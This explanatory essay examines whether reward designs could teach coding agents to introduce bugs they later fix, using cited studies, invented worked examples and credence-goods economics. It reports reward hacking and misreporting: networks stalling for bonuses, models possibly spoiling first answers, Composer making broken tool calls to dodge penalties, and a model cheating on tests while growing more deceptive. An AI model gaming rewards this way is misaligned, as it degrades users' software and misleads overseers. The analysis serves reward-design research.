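A student project at Stanford in 2026 tested a reward much like the billing company's. The students trained a very small network of about 7,000 parameters to direct a language model that repaired faulty Python programs. Each episode lasted up to 20 steps. At each step, the network chose one of eight actions, such as asking the model for an edit, asking it for a new test, running the tests or ending the episode.

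In the simplest version, the network earned 1 if it ended the episode with all the available tests passing, and nothing otherwise. Another version subtracted a little for the computing time and test runs used. The students compared these with a version that added rewards for good working habits:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| First test run after an edit | +0.02 |
| Each reduction of one in the number of failing tests | +0.05 |
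| A valid new test | +0.05 |
| A new test that catches an existing bug | +0.10 |
| Ending without testing | −0.05 |
| Repeating an action | −0.02 |
| A syntax error | −0.05 |
| Redundant new tests | −0.02 |

The list has no penalty for a test that starts failing, so an agent gains 0.05 for each test that starts failing and then passes again. This is the same loophole as in the billing company's count.

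All five training runs with these process rewards ended up solving none of the problems kept out of training, while the version with the penalty for computing solved about 78 percent. In four of the five runs, the network had solved 80 to 90 percent of the problems in an early check, then got worse. Compared with the version with the penalty, test runs made up 31 percent of actions instead of 8 percent, and decisions to end the episode made up 4 percent instead of 19 percent. The average episode lasted 14.5 steps instead of 5.2.

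The students concluded that the network had learned to collect small bonuses for testing and to put off finishing. They had already closed one loophole by rewarding only the first test after each edit, but all five runs collapsed.

This is a clear case of reward hacking, but the students saw no sign that the network was planting bugs. Planting a bug takes an edit, and the network triggered edits less often than before. It also had few means of learning to plant bugs, because it received only summary figures, such as the number of failing tests, and not the code itself. It could trigger an edit but the language model determined the content, so any new bug would have been the language model's mistake.

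Adding tests to collect bonuses was also easier than breaking and repairing code. If the two bonuses for new tests add up, a test that caught an existing bug earned 0.15 in a single step. Breaking and repairing a function takes at least two edits and earns 0.05 per recovered test, plus a few hundredths for running the tests. The bonus for catching bugs may have discouraged repair, since another new test can catch the same bug again if it is left in place. The students did not report how often passing tests began to fail, so we can't tell from their results whether the network also gained reward from accidental damage.

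## How could training over many turns teach it to language-model agents?

A language-model agent writes the code itself, unlike the small network in the Stanford project, so training can directly reinforce edits that plant bugs.

### How the training works

*BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup. The agent receives a repository (a project's code files) containing a bug, a description of the problem, and four tools, for editing files, running commands, searching and ending the attempt. Claude Sonnet 4 took about 40 steps per bug on average. At each training step, the researchers had their model attempt 64 bugs, eight times each.

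The repeated attempts let the training algorithm compare them with one another. In the widely used method called group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, each attempt has an advantage. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, define this as the attempt's reward minus the average reward of its group:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G

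Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

An attempt contains dozens of actions, and the algorithm has to divide the credit among them. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) explains that when the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, every action in the attempt gets the same advantage. If the billing agent breaks the date routine at turn 3, repairs it at turn 7 and passes the final tests, training may strengthen both edits. Breaking the routine doesn't become a lasting habit, because attempts that never break it are at least as likely to succeed and earn the same reward when they do.

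A process reward removes that balance. If designers add a repair bonus to the episode's total, every action gets credit for it. Crediting each action only with the rewards that come after it wouldn't help, because the edit that breaks the routine always comes before the repair bonus.

### Four attempts at the same task

In an invented example, an agent attempts an export function four times and finishes it every time, earning a reward of 1 each time. In the fourth attempt, it also introduces two bugs and fixes them, and the scoring system adds 0.2 per fix.

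| Attempt | Bugs made and fixed | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.4 | +0.3 |

The average reward is 1.1, so training reinforces only the careless attempt and makes the three clean ones less likely. Without the bonus, all four attempts would earn 1 and every advantage would be zero, so the group would have no effect on the agent.

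The result is milder when some attempts fail. If the first attempt had earned 0, the average would be 0.85. The two remaining clean attempts would have an advantage of +0.15 and the careless one +0.55, so training would reinforce all three. The bonus therefore does the most harm on tasks the agent has already mastered, because there it is the only difference in reward between attempts.

A smaller bonus may not help. The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example the standard deviation is about 0.17, so the careless attempt's advantage becomes about 1.7. If the bonus were only 0.02 per fix, the advantage before division would be 0.03 and the standard deviation would be about 0.017, which again gives about 1.7. When every attempt succeeds, cutting the bonus to a tenth therefore leaves the final advantage the same. Baldo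 and colleagues leave out the division, so a smaller bonus has a proportionally smaller effect in their version.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training language models, describes a run that gave bonuses for good working habits whether or not the answer was correct. By step 1302 the reward was still rising while accuracy fell, much as in the Stanford project. The book's solution is to give the bonuses only when the answer is correct, but that wouldn't change the example above, where all four attempts finish the task correctly.

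### Training models to correct themselves

The closest case that researchers have studied in detail is training a model to correct its own answers. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called SCoRe. The model answers a math or coding problem, receives a standard instruction saying there might be an error, and answers again without being told whether its first answer was right. During training, a checker scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

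Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse on its second try at a set of math problems, solving 52.6 percent with its first answer and 41.4 percent with its second. It changed a wrong answer to a right one on 4.6 percent of the problems and a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8 percent. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answer taught the model to give its best answer first and keep it, rather than to correct itself.

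Kumar and colleagues therefore added a bonus for improvement:

b = α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers, and α is a constant that should ideally be larger than 1. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, set α to 10 when they ran the method on other models. The total reward is r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁), which gives four possible results:

| First answer | Second answer | Total reward | With α = 10 |
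|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 + α | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 − α | −9 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |

A model that can answer correctly earns a reward of 2 for giving the right answer twice and 11 for giving a wrong answer and then the right one. If its best answer is right only with probability p, giving that answer twice earns 2p on average, while giving a wrong answer first and saving the best one for the second try earns 11p. Deliberately answering wrong first earns more reward whenever α is above 1, the range Kumar and colleagues recommend.

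The bonus resembles potential-based shaping because it subtracts as much for losing a right answer as it adds for gaining one. But the theorem that shows such shaping is safe relies on a starting state that the agent can't influence, and this bonus starts from the model's own first answer. Adding α × r₁ to the reward for the first answer would solve the problem. The total would become r₁ + (1 + α)r₂, so being right twice would always give the highest total. This change would also remove the extra reward for correcting a mistake, which was the purpose of the bonus.

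### Did models learn to spoil their first answers?

Kumar and colleagues trained in two stages. In the first, only the second answer earned reward, and a penalty kept the first answer close to what the original model would have written. In the second, both answers earned reward, the improvement bonus applied, and a weaker penalty limited how far either answer could move from the original model's. They said they were worried about the opposite failure, in which a model stops correcting itself, but the penalties also make it harder for a model to learn to give wrong first answers that it can then correct. The reward of 1 for a correct first answer is far too small to prevent this by itself, because being right twice earns a total of only 2, while correcting a wrong answer earns 11.

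In math, the bonus improved second answers, with no sign that the model was spoiling its first ones. After training with the bonus, Gemini got 60.0 percent of its first answers and 64.4 percent of its second answers right. Without the bonus, the figures were 60.0 and 62.6 percent. On a coding test, first-answer accuracy fell slightly after training, from 53.7 to 52.4 percent, while second-answer accuracy rose from 56.7 to 64.6 percent. The test has 164 problems, so the fall amounts to two problems and could easily be chance.

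The results from Abbasloo and Cheng are harder to interpret. They trained two models with SCoRe and averaged first-answer accuracy over nine benchmarks. Qwen3-8B improved from 53.3 to 55.3 percent, about as much as it did with other training methods. Gemma-2 9B improved from 27.0 to 32.9 percent, but four other methods brought it to about 37 percent. During SCoRe training, about 5 percent of Gemma's first answers were in a format the checker couldn't read, compared with under 2 percent for every other method. An unreadable answer counts as wrong, which makes the model eligible for the bonus, so the bonus may have taught Gemma to give such answers. Another possible explanation is that Gemma had less opportunity to learn the format, because the first half of SCoRe training gives no reward for the first answer and discourages changes to it. The published figures don't show which explanation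 is right.

Abbasloo and Cheng report the behavior directly, but for a reward they designed. In their method, a model answers a question, writes the strongest case it can against its answer, and then decides whether to change the answer. They warn that a reward for correcting a flawed answer "creates an obvious exploit", because the model can make its first answer worse to have something to correct. They say this "has been observed in this codebase", but not in which run or how often. That single sentence, in an appendix, is the closest public report of a language model learning to create a problem that it then solves.

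First answers did not get worse in the published runs, and the final version of the reward helps to explain why. A model that is right throughout earns 1 for its first answer, 1 for its final answer and 0.4 for correctly judging the argument against its first answer, a total of 2.4. If the first answer and the argument against it are both wrong, a correct final answer earns 2 instead of 1, and the 0.4 again brings the total to 2.4. A model that deliberately gets its first answer wrong can therefore earn at most what it would have earned by being right throughout.

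*PEGRL* (2026), a later method for machine translation, has the model revise the same draft several times and compares the revisions with one another. Rewarding improvement over the draft has the same effect as rewarding final quality, because subtracting the draft's score from every revision's score lowers the group average by the same amount. The draft's own reward is the average reward of its revisions, so the model gains nothing by leaving obvious faults in it.

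*ReflexiCoder* (2026) rewards each gain in quality between revisions of a program and penalizes each decline, partly so that the model won't sacrifice good answers for later gains. But this kind of penalty can't discourage a weak first draft, because there is no earlier version to compare it with.

Penalizing first answers for moving away from the original model's can also make training collapse. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) found this in small models, whose reward fell to zero. Their first and second answers were so similar that restricting the first probably restricted the second too.

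### When making problems is the assigned job

To create practice bugs for BugPilot, Sonwane and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to add features to existing software without breaking what already worked. When a new feature broke a test, they kept the broken code as a practice bug. If nothing broke, they asked Claude to keep changing the code until something did, so the number of bugs doesn't measure how often an agent breaks things in normal work.

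The researchers also asked Claude to plant bugs deliberately. Claude later fixed 55 percent of the planted bugs but only 41 percent of those that came from adding features. An agent trying to make its repairs easy would therefore do better to plant bugs than to rely on accidental ones. In BugPilot, however, Claude earned no reward for creating or fixing bugs. The researchers used its successful repairs to train a different model.

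Other systems also train the problem-maker. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, had two policies, Alice and Bob, take turns controlling the same agent. In one version, Alice changes something in a small maze, for example by switching off a light or closing a door, and Bob has to put everything back. Apart from a scaling constant, their rewards are

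R_Bob = −t_Bob

R_Alice = max(0, t_Bob − t_Alice)

where t is the number of steps each one takes. If Alice takes 5 steps and Bob takes 12, Alice earns 7 and Bob earns −12. Alice does best by finding the simplest task that Bob can't yet do, so the tasks get harder as Bob improves.

Alice and Bob have separate networks and separate rewards. A single policy that collected both rewards would gain nothing by making a mess. Its total in this example would be 7 − 12 = −5. The total is never above zero, and the best joint strategy is to change nothing.

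In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, a single model both injects bugs and solves them, using the same weights but a different prompt for each job. The solver typically makes eight attempts at a bug, and s is the fraction that succeed. The solver earns 1 for a successful attempt and −1 for a failure. The injector earns 1 − 1.8s if some attempts succeed and others fail, −0.8 if all succeed or all fail, and −1 if the bug fails a set of validity checks. As long as at least one attempt succeeds, the injector earns more when the solver succeeds less often. With two successes in eight, the injector earns 0.55 and the solver averages −0.5. With seven successes, the injector earns about −0.58 and the solver averages 0.75.

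These opposing rewards disappear if an agent starts doing both jobs within one episode without being told to. The billing agent collects the full bonus for every repair, so it does best with bugs that are trivial to fix. It can also remember what it changed, while the self-play solver starts with a fresh context and a repository whose edit history the researchers have deleted. The billing agent's bug is mixed in with its ordinary edits, whereas the self-play injector has to submit its bug as a labeled file. The billing agent's bug is also in software the company intends to use. *SWE-growth* (2026), which describes another bug-injection method, recommends confining such work to isolated environments because someone could misuse the method to introduce real defects.

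Models assigned to create problems also exploit the rewards for doing so. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common reward for the model that proposes tasks, equal to the fraction of attempts that fail. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) instead starts from a reward that is highest when half the attempts succeed, and warns that proposers often exploit it by inventing ill-posed or unsolvable tasks that only look difficult. It therefore rewards only tasks that pass a quality check.

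The self-play researchers show in theory that a capable enough injector could keep its own reward high while the solver learns nothing useful, for example by making success depend on chance or by planting only one narrow kind of bug. Their experiments suggest that the real injector was far from doing this. When they replaced the solve-rate reward with a simple reward for valid bugs, the results were almost the same. They suspect that the injector could learn too little about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number. A repair bonus would probably be easier to learn from, because the agent earns it for specific repairs in the same episode.

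It is not known whether practice at planting bugs makes a model more likely to plant them when nobody asks. The self-play researchers tested how many real software issues their model could fix, and its score on one standard benchmark rose by 10.4 percentage points. That benchmark doesn't measure how often a model breaks something and then repairs it while fixing an issue.

### What language-model agents have done

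Training over many turns doesn't by itself prevent reward hacking. Baldo and colleagues trained a model to reply as a clinical counselor, using a scoring model based on psychologists' preferences. The score kept rising over 200 training steps, but performance on an independent benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60 percent of replies began with "Okay". The researchers then trained the model on conversations of several turns with a simulated user, but reward hacking still occurred.

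*Kevin* (2025) reports similar problems in multi-turn training on code for graphics processors. The models were supposed to write faster versions of existing programs, but smaller models often copied the original. A stronger model sped up the simple operations and left the ones worth improving unchanged. The researchers added stricter checks that gave such answers no reward. They explain that when a model rarely writes a correct program, the hacked attempts may be the only ones in a group that receive any reward, and training then reinforces them strongly.

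Agents that cheat in training may also misrepresent what they did. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that learned to cheat on unit tests while training on programming tasks. As training continued, it scored higher on measures of deception about tools and sabotage of oversight, while a baseline model scored lower on both. An agent that earns repair bonuses could mislead by truthfully reporting that it fixed two bugs without mentioning that it had introduced them. But neither measure shows how often agents exaggerate their repairs.

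A model can also pick up a hack during use, without further training. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted loopholes in text games, such as a hidden file containing the solution. Twelve models used a loophole in 17.2 percent of runs on average, ranging from 8.5 to 28.5 percent. In a separate experiment, five models played ten games of Wordle in a row and kept their memory of earlier games. Two never used the loophole. The other three often needed several games to discover it, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. Explicitly forbidding hacks made them less common but didn't eliminate them.

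These loopholes were already in the games, so the models didn't create a problem in order to solve it. Still, an agent that works on the same software for weeks and can see its own score might similarly keep breaking and repairing the software if that raises its score, even if it first did so by accident.

No laboratory or outside researcher appears to have publicly reported a deployed agent that planted a defect to earn a reward for fixing it. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen, because the finished software would work and few people would examine how it was made. But the lack of reports would also be expected if developers reward only the final result, as the self-play system does for its solver.

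## How could feedback from earlier deployments or training rounds reward it?

Rewarding only the final result removes the gain from breaking and repairing code within one episode, because the training system scores the finished software and then resets it. Software that people are using is not reset, so if a deployed agent leaves a bug in March, a customer may ask the same agent to fix it in June. The company that trains the agent may then count the repair as a success.

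### An agent that makes its own work easier

Suppose the billing company now has its agent answer support tickets, each reporting one fault. Customers file 100 tickets a month about faults the agent didn't cause, and the agent solves 60 of them. A careless version of the agent also solves 60 of these, but its past edits cause another 100 tickets a month. It solves 95 of those because the bugs it leaves behind are simple.

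| | Careful version | Careless version |
|---|---|---|
| Natural tickets solved | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Tickets from its own bugs solved | none filed | 95 of 100 |
| Success rate | 60% | 77.5% |
| Tickets left unsolved | 40 | 45 |

The careless version has the higher success rate, although customers run into twice as many faults and five more stay unsolved each month. Even if it were much worse at natural tickets and solved only 30 of them, its success rate would still be higher, at 62.5 percent.

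No single episode gives the agent extra reward for introducing a bug, and repairing one earns the same reward as any other ticket. The advantage appears only when someone adds up a month of results and compares the two versions.

Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives a formula that separates the two effects mixed together in such a comparison. The performance effect is the change in success on the same set of requests, and the composition effect is the change due to receiving different requests. In the ticket example, the performance effect is zero and the composition effect accounts for all 17.5 points. Li shows that replaying the same requests to both versions measures only the performance effect. An A/B test, which randomly assigns live users to versions, measures the sum of both effects.

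Li writes about chat users rather than bugs, also using invented examples. Li warns that a model could raise its score by steering users toward easy requests, for instance by suggesting simple follow-up tasks. The composition effect can also give a better model a lower score. In one example, a model writes routine emails so well that users trust it with difficult ones, and its overall success rate is 81 percent, compared with 87 percent for a weaker model that users give mostly easy work.

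The ticket example assumes that an agent's own bugs are easier for it to fix than natural ones, and the evidence on this is mixed. In Sonwane and colleagues' BugPilot experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 63.5 percent of bugs taken from human edits, but only 41 percent of the bugs it had caused itself while adding features. At those rates, an agent's success rate would fall to about 52 percent if it had caused half the bugs in its tickets. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, had four models rewrite missing functions and then try to fix an issue in the same software. The models did worse with agent-written code than with the human original in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points.

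Other results suggest that the bugs agents leave behind can be easy to repair. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 cases from open-source projects in which one change introduced a defect and a later change repaired it. When the researchers described the defect, five models repaired it in 91.2 percent of cases. The same models completed about 75 percent of the original tasks.

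Humans had introduced the original defects, but models given the same tasks usually left the same defects behind. Eleven models completed an average of 60.7 percent of the tasks, but only 14.8 percent of the tasks without the defect. An agent can therefore create easy repair work for later without learning anything new. Instructions can change how often this happens. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol to think about unstated edge cases raised the share of tasks it completed without the defect from 18.4 to 31.6 percent. Feedback from training could plausibly make such defects more or less common.

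### An early test of hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how training can favor a behavior that is rewarded only through its effect on later inputs. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in its own inputs. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning more about its readers or by driving away those who are hard to predict. Such a shift can also be desirable, as when a collision warning system reduces near-collisions.

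Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present if a behavior would improve the learner's score. They call the incentive revealed if a learner with unlimited capacity and experience would pick up the behavior more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. They asked whether changing the training method could reveal a hidden incentive without changing the reward.

The training had two levels. In the inner loop, each learner adjusted itself using ordinary feedback from its own environment. The outer loop compared learners and selected which ones to keep, mostly through population-based training. This method runs many learners in parallel and pauses after a fixed number of steps, called the interval. It then overwrites the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate.

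They built two very simple environments, called unit tests. In one, the learner had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best guess for each was zero. But a guess above 0.5 for one number made the other easier to predict on the next step. A learner failed the test if it accepted a larger error now in exchange for easier predictions later.

The other was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. The paper calls refusing to cooperate "defecting."

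| | Refuses now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Refused on the previous step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the previous step | +0.5 | 0 |

An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always refuses earns −0.5. But refusing always earns more at the current step, and the researchers set the discount factor to zero so that the inner loop counted only the current reward. They therefore treated cooperation as the failure, because it meant the agent was giving up reward now to improve its future conditions.

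Without an outer loop, the learners almost never failed either test. With population-based training they often did, especially when the population was large and the interval between outer-loop updates was short. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that happens to cooperate, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it. The inner loop still gave no weight to future rewards, but the outer loop kept the learners that were scoring well, which tended to be those that had recently cooperated.

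Population-based training revealed the incentive even when the interval was a single step, so that the outer loop used only one reward from each agent. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because an agent's current behavior is a good guide to what it did on the previous step. Suppose five agents all cooperate and one starts refusing. It earns 0.5, so the outer loop copies it over another agent. On the next step, the original refuser earns −0.5, because its own earlier refusal has worsened its conditions, and the outer loop overwrites it. This keeps happening, so refusing never takes over.

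An outer loop isn't always necessary. The researchers also tested Q-learning, which in this setup kept a running average of the reward for each action and ignored future rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent still ended up mostly cooperating. It usually repeated its previous action, so cooperation mostly earned 0 and refusal mostly earned −0.5. The previous action explained this difference, but the running averages didn't account for it. This happened only under starting conditions that the researchers had chosen to make it possible.

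They also built a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers became more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. Recommenders with population-based training caused less change than the others when their accuracy was below 60 percent, and more when it was higher.

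### Swapping learners between environments

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then improves conditions for whichever learner arrives next, so it gains no advantage when the outer loop compares learners. In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly its level without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

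In the news simulation, swapping did not noticeably slow or reduce the changes in readers, and it hampered learning when there was no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuited to that setting because the copies of the environment diverge, and a recommender that works for one set of readers may not work for another. Customers' codebases differ from one another even more than sets of readers do, so the same problem would probably arise with coding agents.

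These experiments are six years old and used very small learners, including a policy with a single adjustable number. There appears to be no published version of the unit tests for language-model coding agents. Later writing clarifies when to expect the problem, though. The essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that a language model's training normally ignores the consequences of what the model writes, because the training text doesn't depend on the model's actions. It does depend on them when developers train on text that models have produced. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* deliberately creates this dependence by reusing failed repairs as practice bugs.

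### Cursor's live training

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding agent Composer on the agent's work for real customers. Most of the training still takes place in the simulated coding sessions that Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes. But simulations can't fully reproduce the person giving the instructions. Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer 2, also says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell when it is in a simulation, and tries tricks there to get a better reward.

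*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes Cursor's live training. Cursor gives customers the current version of the model and collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from their sessions. It converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model's weights, runs tests to catch any decline, and releases the result. The cycle takes about five hours.

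In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, live training raised the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the codebase by 2.28 percent. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent and response times by 10.3 percent. The post gives no margins of error. Because these figures come from A/B tests, they reflect any change in what users asked for as well as in how well Composer did it.

Jackson and colleagues disclosed two ways in which Composer had exploited the rewards. One involved the tool calls it uses to do things like read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. For example, if success earns 1 and failure earns −1, real attempts at a task Composer would solve 30 percent of the time earn −0.4 on average, while a broken call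 earns nothing. The penalties make real attempts at hard tasks less likely, and broken calls can take their place. Cursor solved this by counting broken calls as failures.

In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it wouldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop and changed the reward.

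In both exploits, as in the ticket example, the agent can improve its score without getting better at programming. Composer kept likely failures out of the record, while the careless ticket agent adds likely successes to it. Composer did not manufacture defects, however. A broken tool call does no lasting damage to the customer's software, a question leaves the code unchanged, and Composer earned no reward for a later repair in either case.

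### Do real users expose the cheating?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, but argue that it is "harder for the model to get away with". In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want working software and complain when they don't get it, so each attempted hack produces something like a bug report.

This argument is reasonable for failures that show up quickly. A user who asks for an edit and gets only questions will notice, and Cursor could see the number of edits falling. Composer usually receives a user's response within an hour of suggesting an edit. But if an edit contains a bug that stays hidden for weeks, the user has no reason to complain within that hour and the edit stays in the codebase, so it looks like a success by both of Cursor's measures of user response.

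Delays of that length are common. In the missed-defect study by Patel and colleagues, the median time between the original change and the repair was 88 days. One change to Pytest, a widely used testing tool, passed its tests and review, and users reported the damage 23 days later. At one release every five hours, Cursor could replace Composer about 420 times in 88 days.

Some bugs last much longer. In *SWE-sweep* (2026), a test of whether agents can find bugs on their own, the faulty lines had gone unchanged for a median of 481 days, and developers did not fix them for another 293. *PROBE* (2026) estimates that more than two-thirds of the genuine bugs that agents report would go unfixed for at least a decade at the maintainers' current pace. Both studies concern open-source projects, and Cursor's customers may find bugs sooner. Fix times vary widely even for AI-written code, where *Debt Behind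 the AI Boom* (2026) describes an error-handling problem that developers fixed within hours and an undefined variable that took 42 days.

An agent gains from introducing a defect only if the defect stays hidden until the original edit has earned its reward, and then becomes noticeable enough for someone to ask for a repair. Holding back part of the reward for some months would give more of these defects time to appear before the agent receives the full reward.

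There is some evidence against a general rise in defects from AI-written code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) looked at more than 60 million human bug fixes and checked whether an AI agent had made the previous change to the same file. Agents had made that change less often than their overall share of changes would predict, at 0.33 times the expected rate for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider. But the previous change to a file isn't necessarily the one that caused the bug. The comparison also counts only human fixes, so it would miss bugs that an agent introduces and then repairs itself.

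### Updates, versions and customers

Three processes could favor the careless ticket agent, and they respond to different things.

**Gradient updates**, the adjustments to a model's weights during training, can favor a bug-causing edit over a correct one only if the bug-causing edit gets credit for something the correct edit doesn't. If the company scores each session separately, the later repair adds nothing to the reward for the original edit, so the updates mostly don't reflect the incentive to cause bugs. Training can still favor carelessness. Cursor's simulated training subtracts reward for extra tokens, tool calls and turns, so an agent that skips a check scores slightly higher unless something catches the mistake.

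Longer sessions make it more likely that the damage and the repair fall within the same scored episode, where a process reward can credit both. Jackson and colleagues expect users to leave agents working for hours between responses. A single bad action also has little effect on the reward for a long session. Cursor says that for Composer 2.5, a later model, one invalid tool call among hundreds barely changes the final reward. To address this, the company inserts a written hint at the turn where the mistake occurred and trains the model on that turn, but this requires knowing which turn that was.

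**Choosing among model versions** is closer to population-based training, because the company judges each version on everything that happened while it was in use. This choice can favor the careless version even if no update credits a bug-causing edit, but only if the version that caused the bugs also receives the resulting tickets before the comparison ends. In the unit tests, the consequences arrived on the next step. If bugs took a median of 88 days to return, a five-hour trial would miss nearly all of them, while a three-month trial would include many.

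Sending each new ticket to a randomly chosen version would work like context swapping, since both versions would then share the easy tickets. Replaying the same natural tickets to both would also remove the careless version's advantage. But either method would leave the two versions with the same success rate, because neither counts the extra faults that customers experience.

**Customers' repeat business** can reward carelessness even if the company never retrains the agent. If the seller charges for each solved ticket, the careless version brings in 155 fees a month and the careful one 60. A customer who looks only at the success rate may renew the contract, but one who tracks outages may cancel it. Contracts often last long enough for slow-developing bugs to appear, so customers could punish faults that a five-hour training cycle misses, if they knew the agent had caused them.

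## What does economics say about experts who both diagnose and repair?

*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence good" and gave repair services as a typical example.

Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, trace the risk of unnecessary repairs to two conditions identified in Darby and Karni's 1973 paper: the seller knows far more than the customer about what is wrong, and having one person diagnose and repair is cheaper. Darby and Karni noted that the damage is easiest to fix "while the transmission or belly is open". They argued that competition limits fraud without eliminating it. A garage that recommends more work earns more from each customer who agrees, but more customers go elsewhere, so it exaggerates until the added earnings are offset by the lost business.

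Later models gave conflicting answers about when experts cheat. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) presents a simple model that reproduces most of those answers and shows which assumptions lead to each.

### The basic model

A customer has either a minor or a major problem and knows only the odds of each. A cheap treatment fixes the minor problem, and an expensive one fixes both. The expert posts a price for each treatment, then examines the customer and learns which problem it is. Afterwards, the customer learns only whether the problem is gone.

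Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, illustrate this with a car whose cooler leaks. A minor leak needs only a new gasket, while a major one needs a new cooler. Suppose a gasket costs the mechanic 2 to fit and a cooler costs 6, and the posted prices are 4 and 10. The mechanic then has six options:

| Leak | Part fitted | Part billed | Profit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
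| Minor | Gasket | Gasket | 2 | Honest |
| Minor | Cooler | Cooler | 4 | Overtreatment |
| Minor | Gasket | Cooler | 8 | Overcharging |
| Major | Cooler | Cooler | 4 | Honest |
| Major | Gasket | Gasket | 2 | Undertreatment |
| Major | Gasket | Cooler | 8 | Undertreatment and overcharging |

The driver notices a problem only in the last two cases, when the car still leaks. In the other four, the car works and the driver can't tell whether the mechanic was honest.

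Two rules limit what the mechanic can do. Liability requires the mechanic to solve the problem, which prevents undertreatment. Verifiability prevents overcharging because the driver can check which part the mechanic fitted, for example by asking for the old one.

Without either rule, the mechanic fits a gasket in every car and bills for a cooler, earning 8 each time. Drivers expect this, and if a working car isn't worth enough to them, they stop coming and the market disappears. With liability alone, the mechanic repairs every car properly but bills every driver for a cooler. With verifiability, with or without liability, the mechanic fits a cooler in every car. Overtreatment is a problem only when the customer can check what the expert did, because otherwise it is cheaper to bill for a cooler without fitting one.

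Dulleck and Kerschbamer also assume commitment, meaning that customers get treatment from the expert who diagnosed them. This rules out second opinions, which can keep experts honest but make customers pay for more than one diagnosis.

### Prices that keep the expert honest

Suppose there is verifiability but no liability, and the mechanic charges 4 for a gasket and lowers the price of a cooler from 10 to 8. The markup, which is the price minus the mechanic's cost, is now 2 for either part, so the mechanic gains nothing by recommending the wrong one. If the cooler's price were still 10, its markup would be 4, and the mechanic would sell every driver a cooler. If its price were 7, its markup would be 1, and the mechanic would sell every driver a gasket, including those whose cars would go on leaking.

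Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that experts will choose equal markups without regulation, because customers can predict an expert's behavior from the prices. Suppose a working car is worth 12 to the driver, half of all leaks are major and diagnosis is free. A lone mechanic with a higher markup on coolers can charge at most 12 for one, for a profit of 6. If the markup is higher on gaskets, the repair works only half the time, so drivers will pay at most 6 and the profit is 4. With equal markups, the average repair costs the mechanic 4 and drivers will pay 12 on average, so the mechanic can charge 10 and 14 and earn 8. Honesty is the most profitable choice because it avoids waste and the mechanic keeps the savings. Two or more competing mechanics still choose equal markups, but competition drives those markups to zero.

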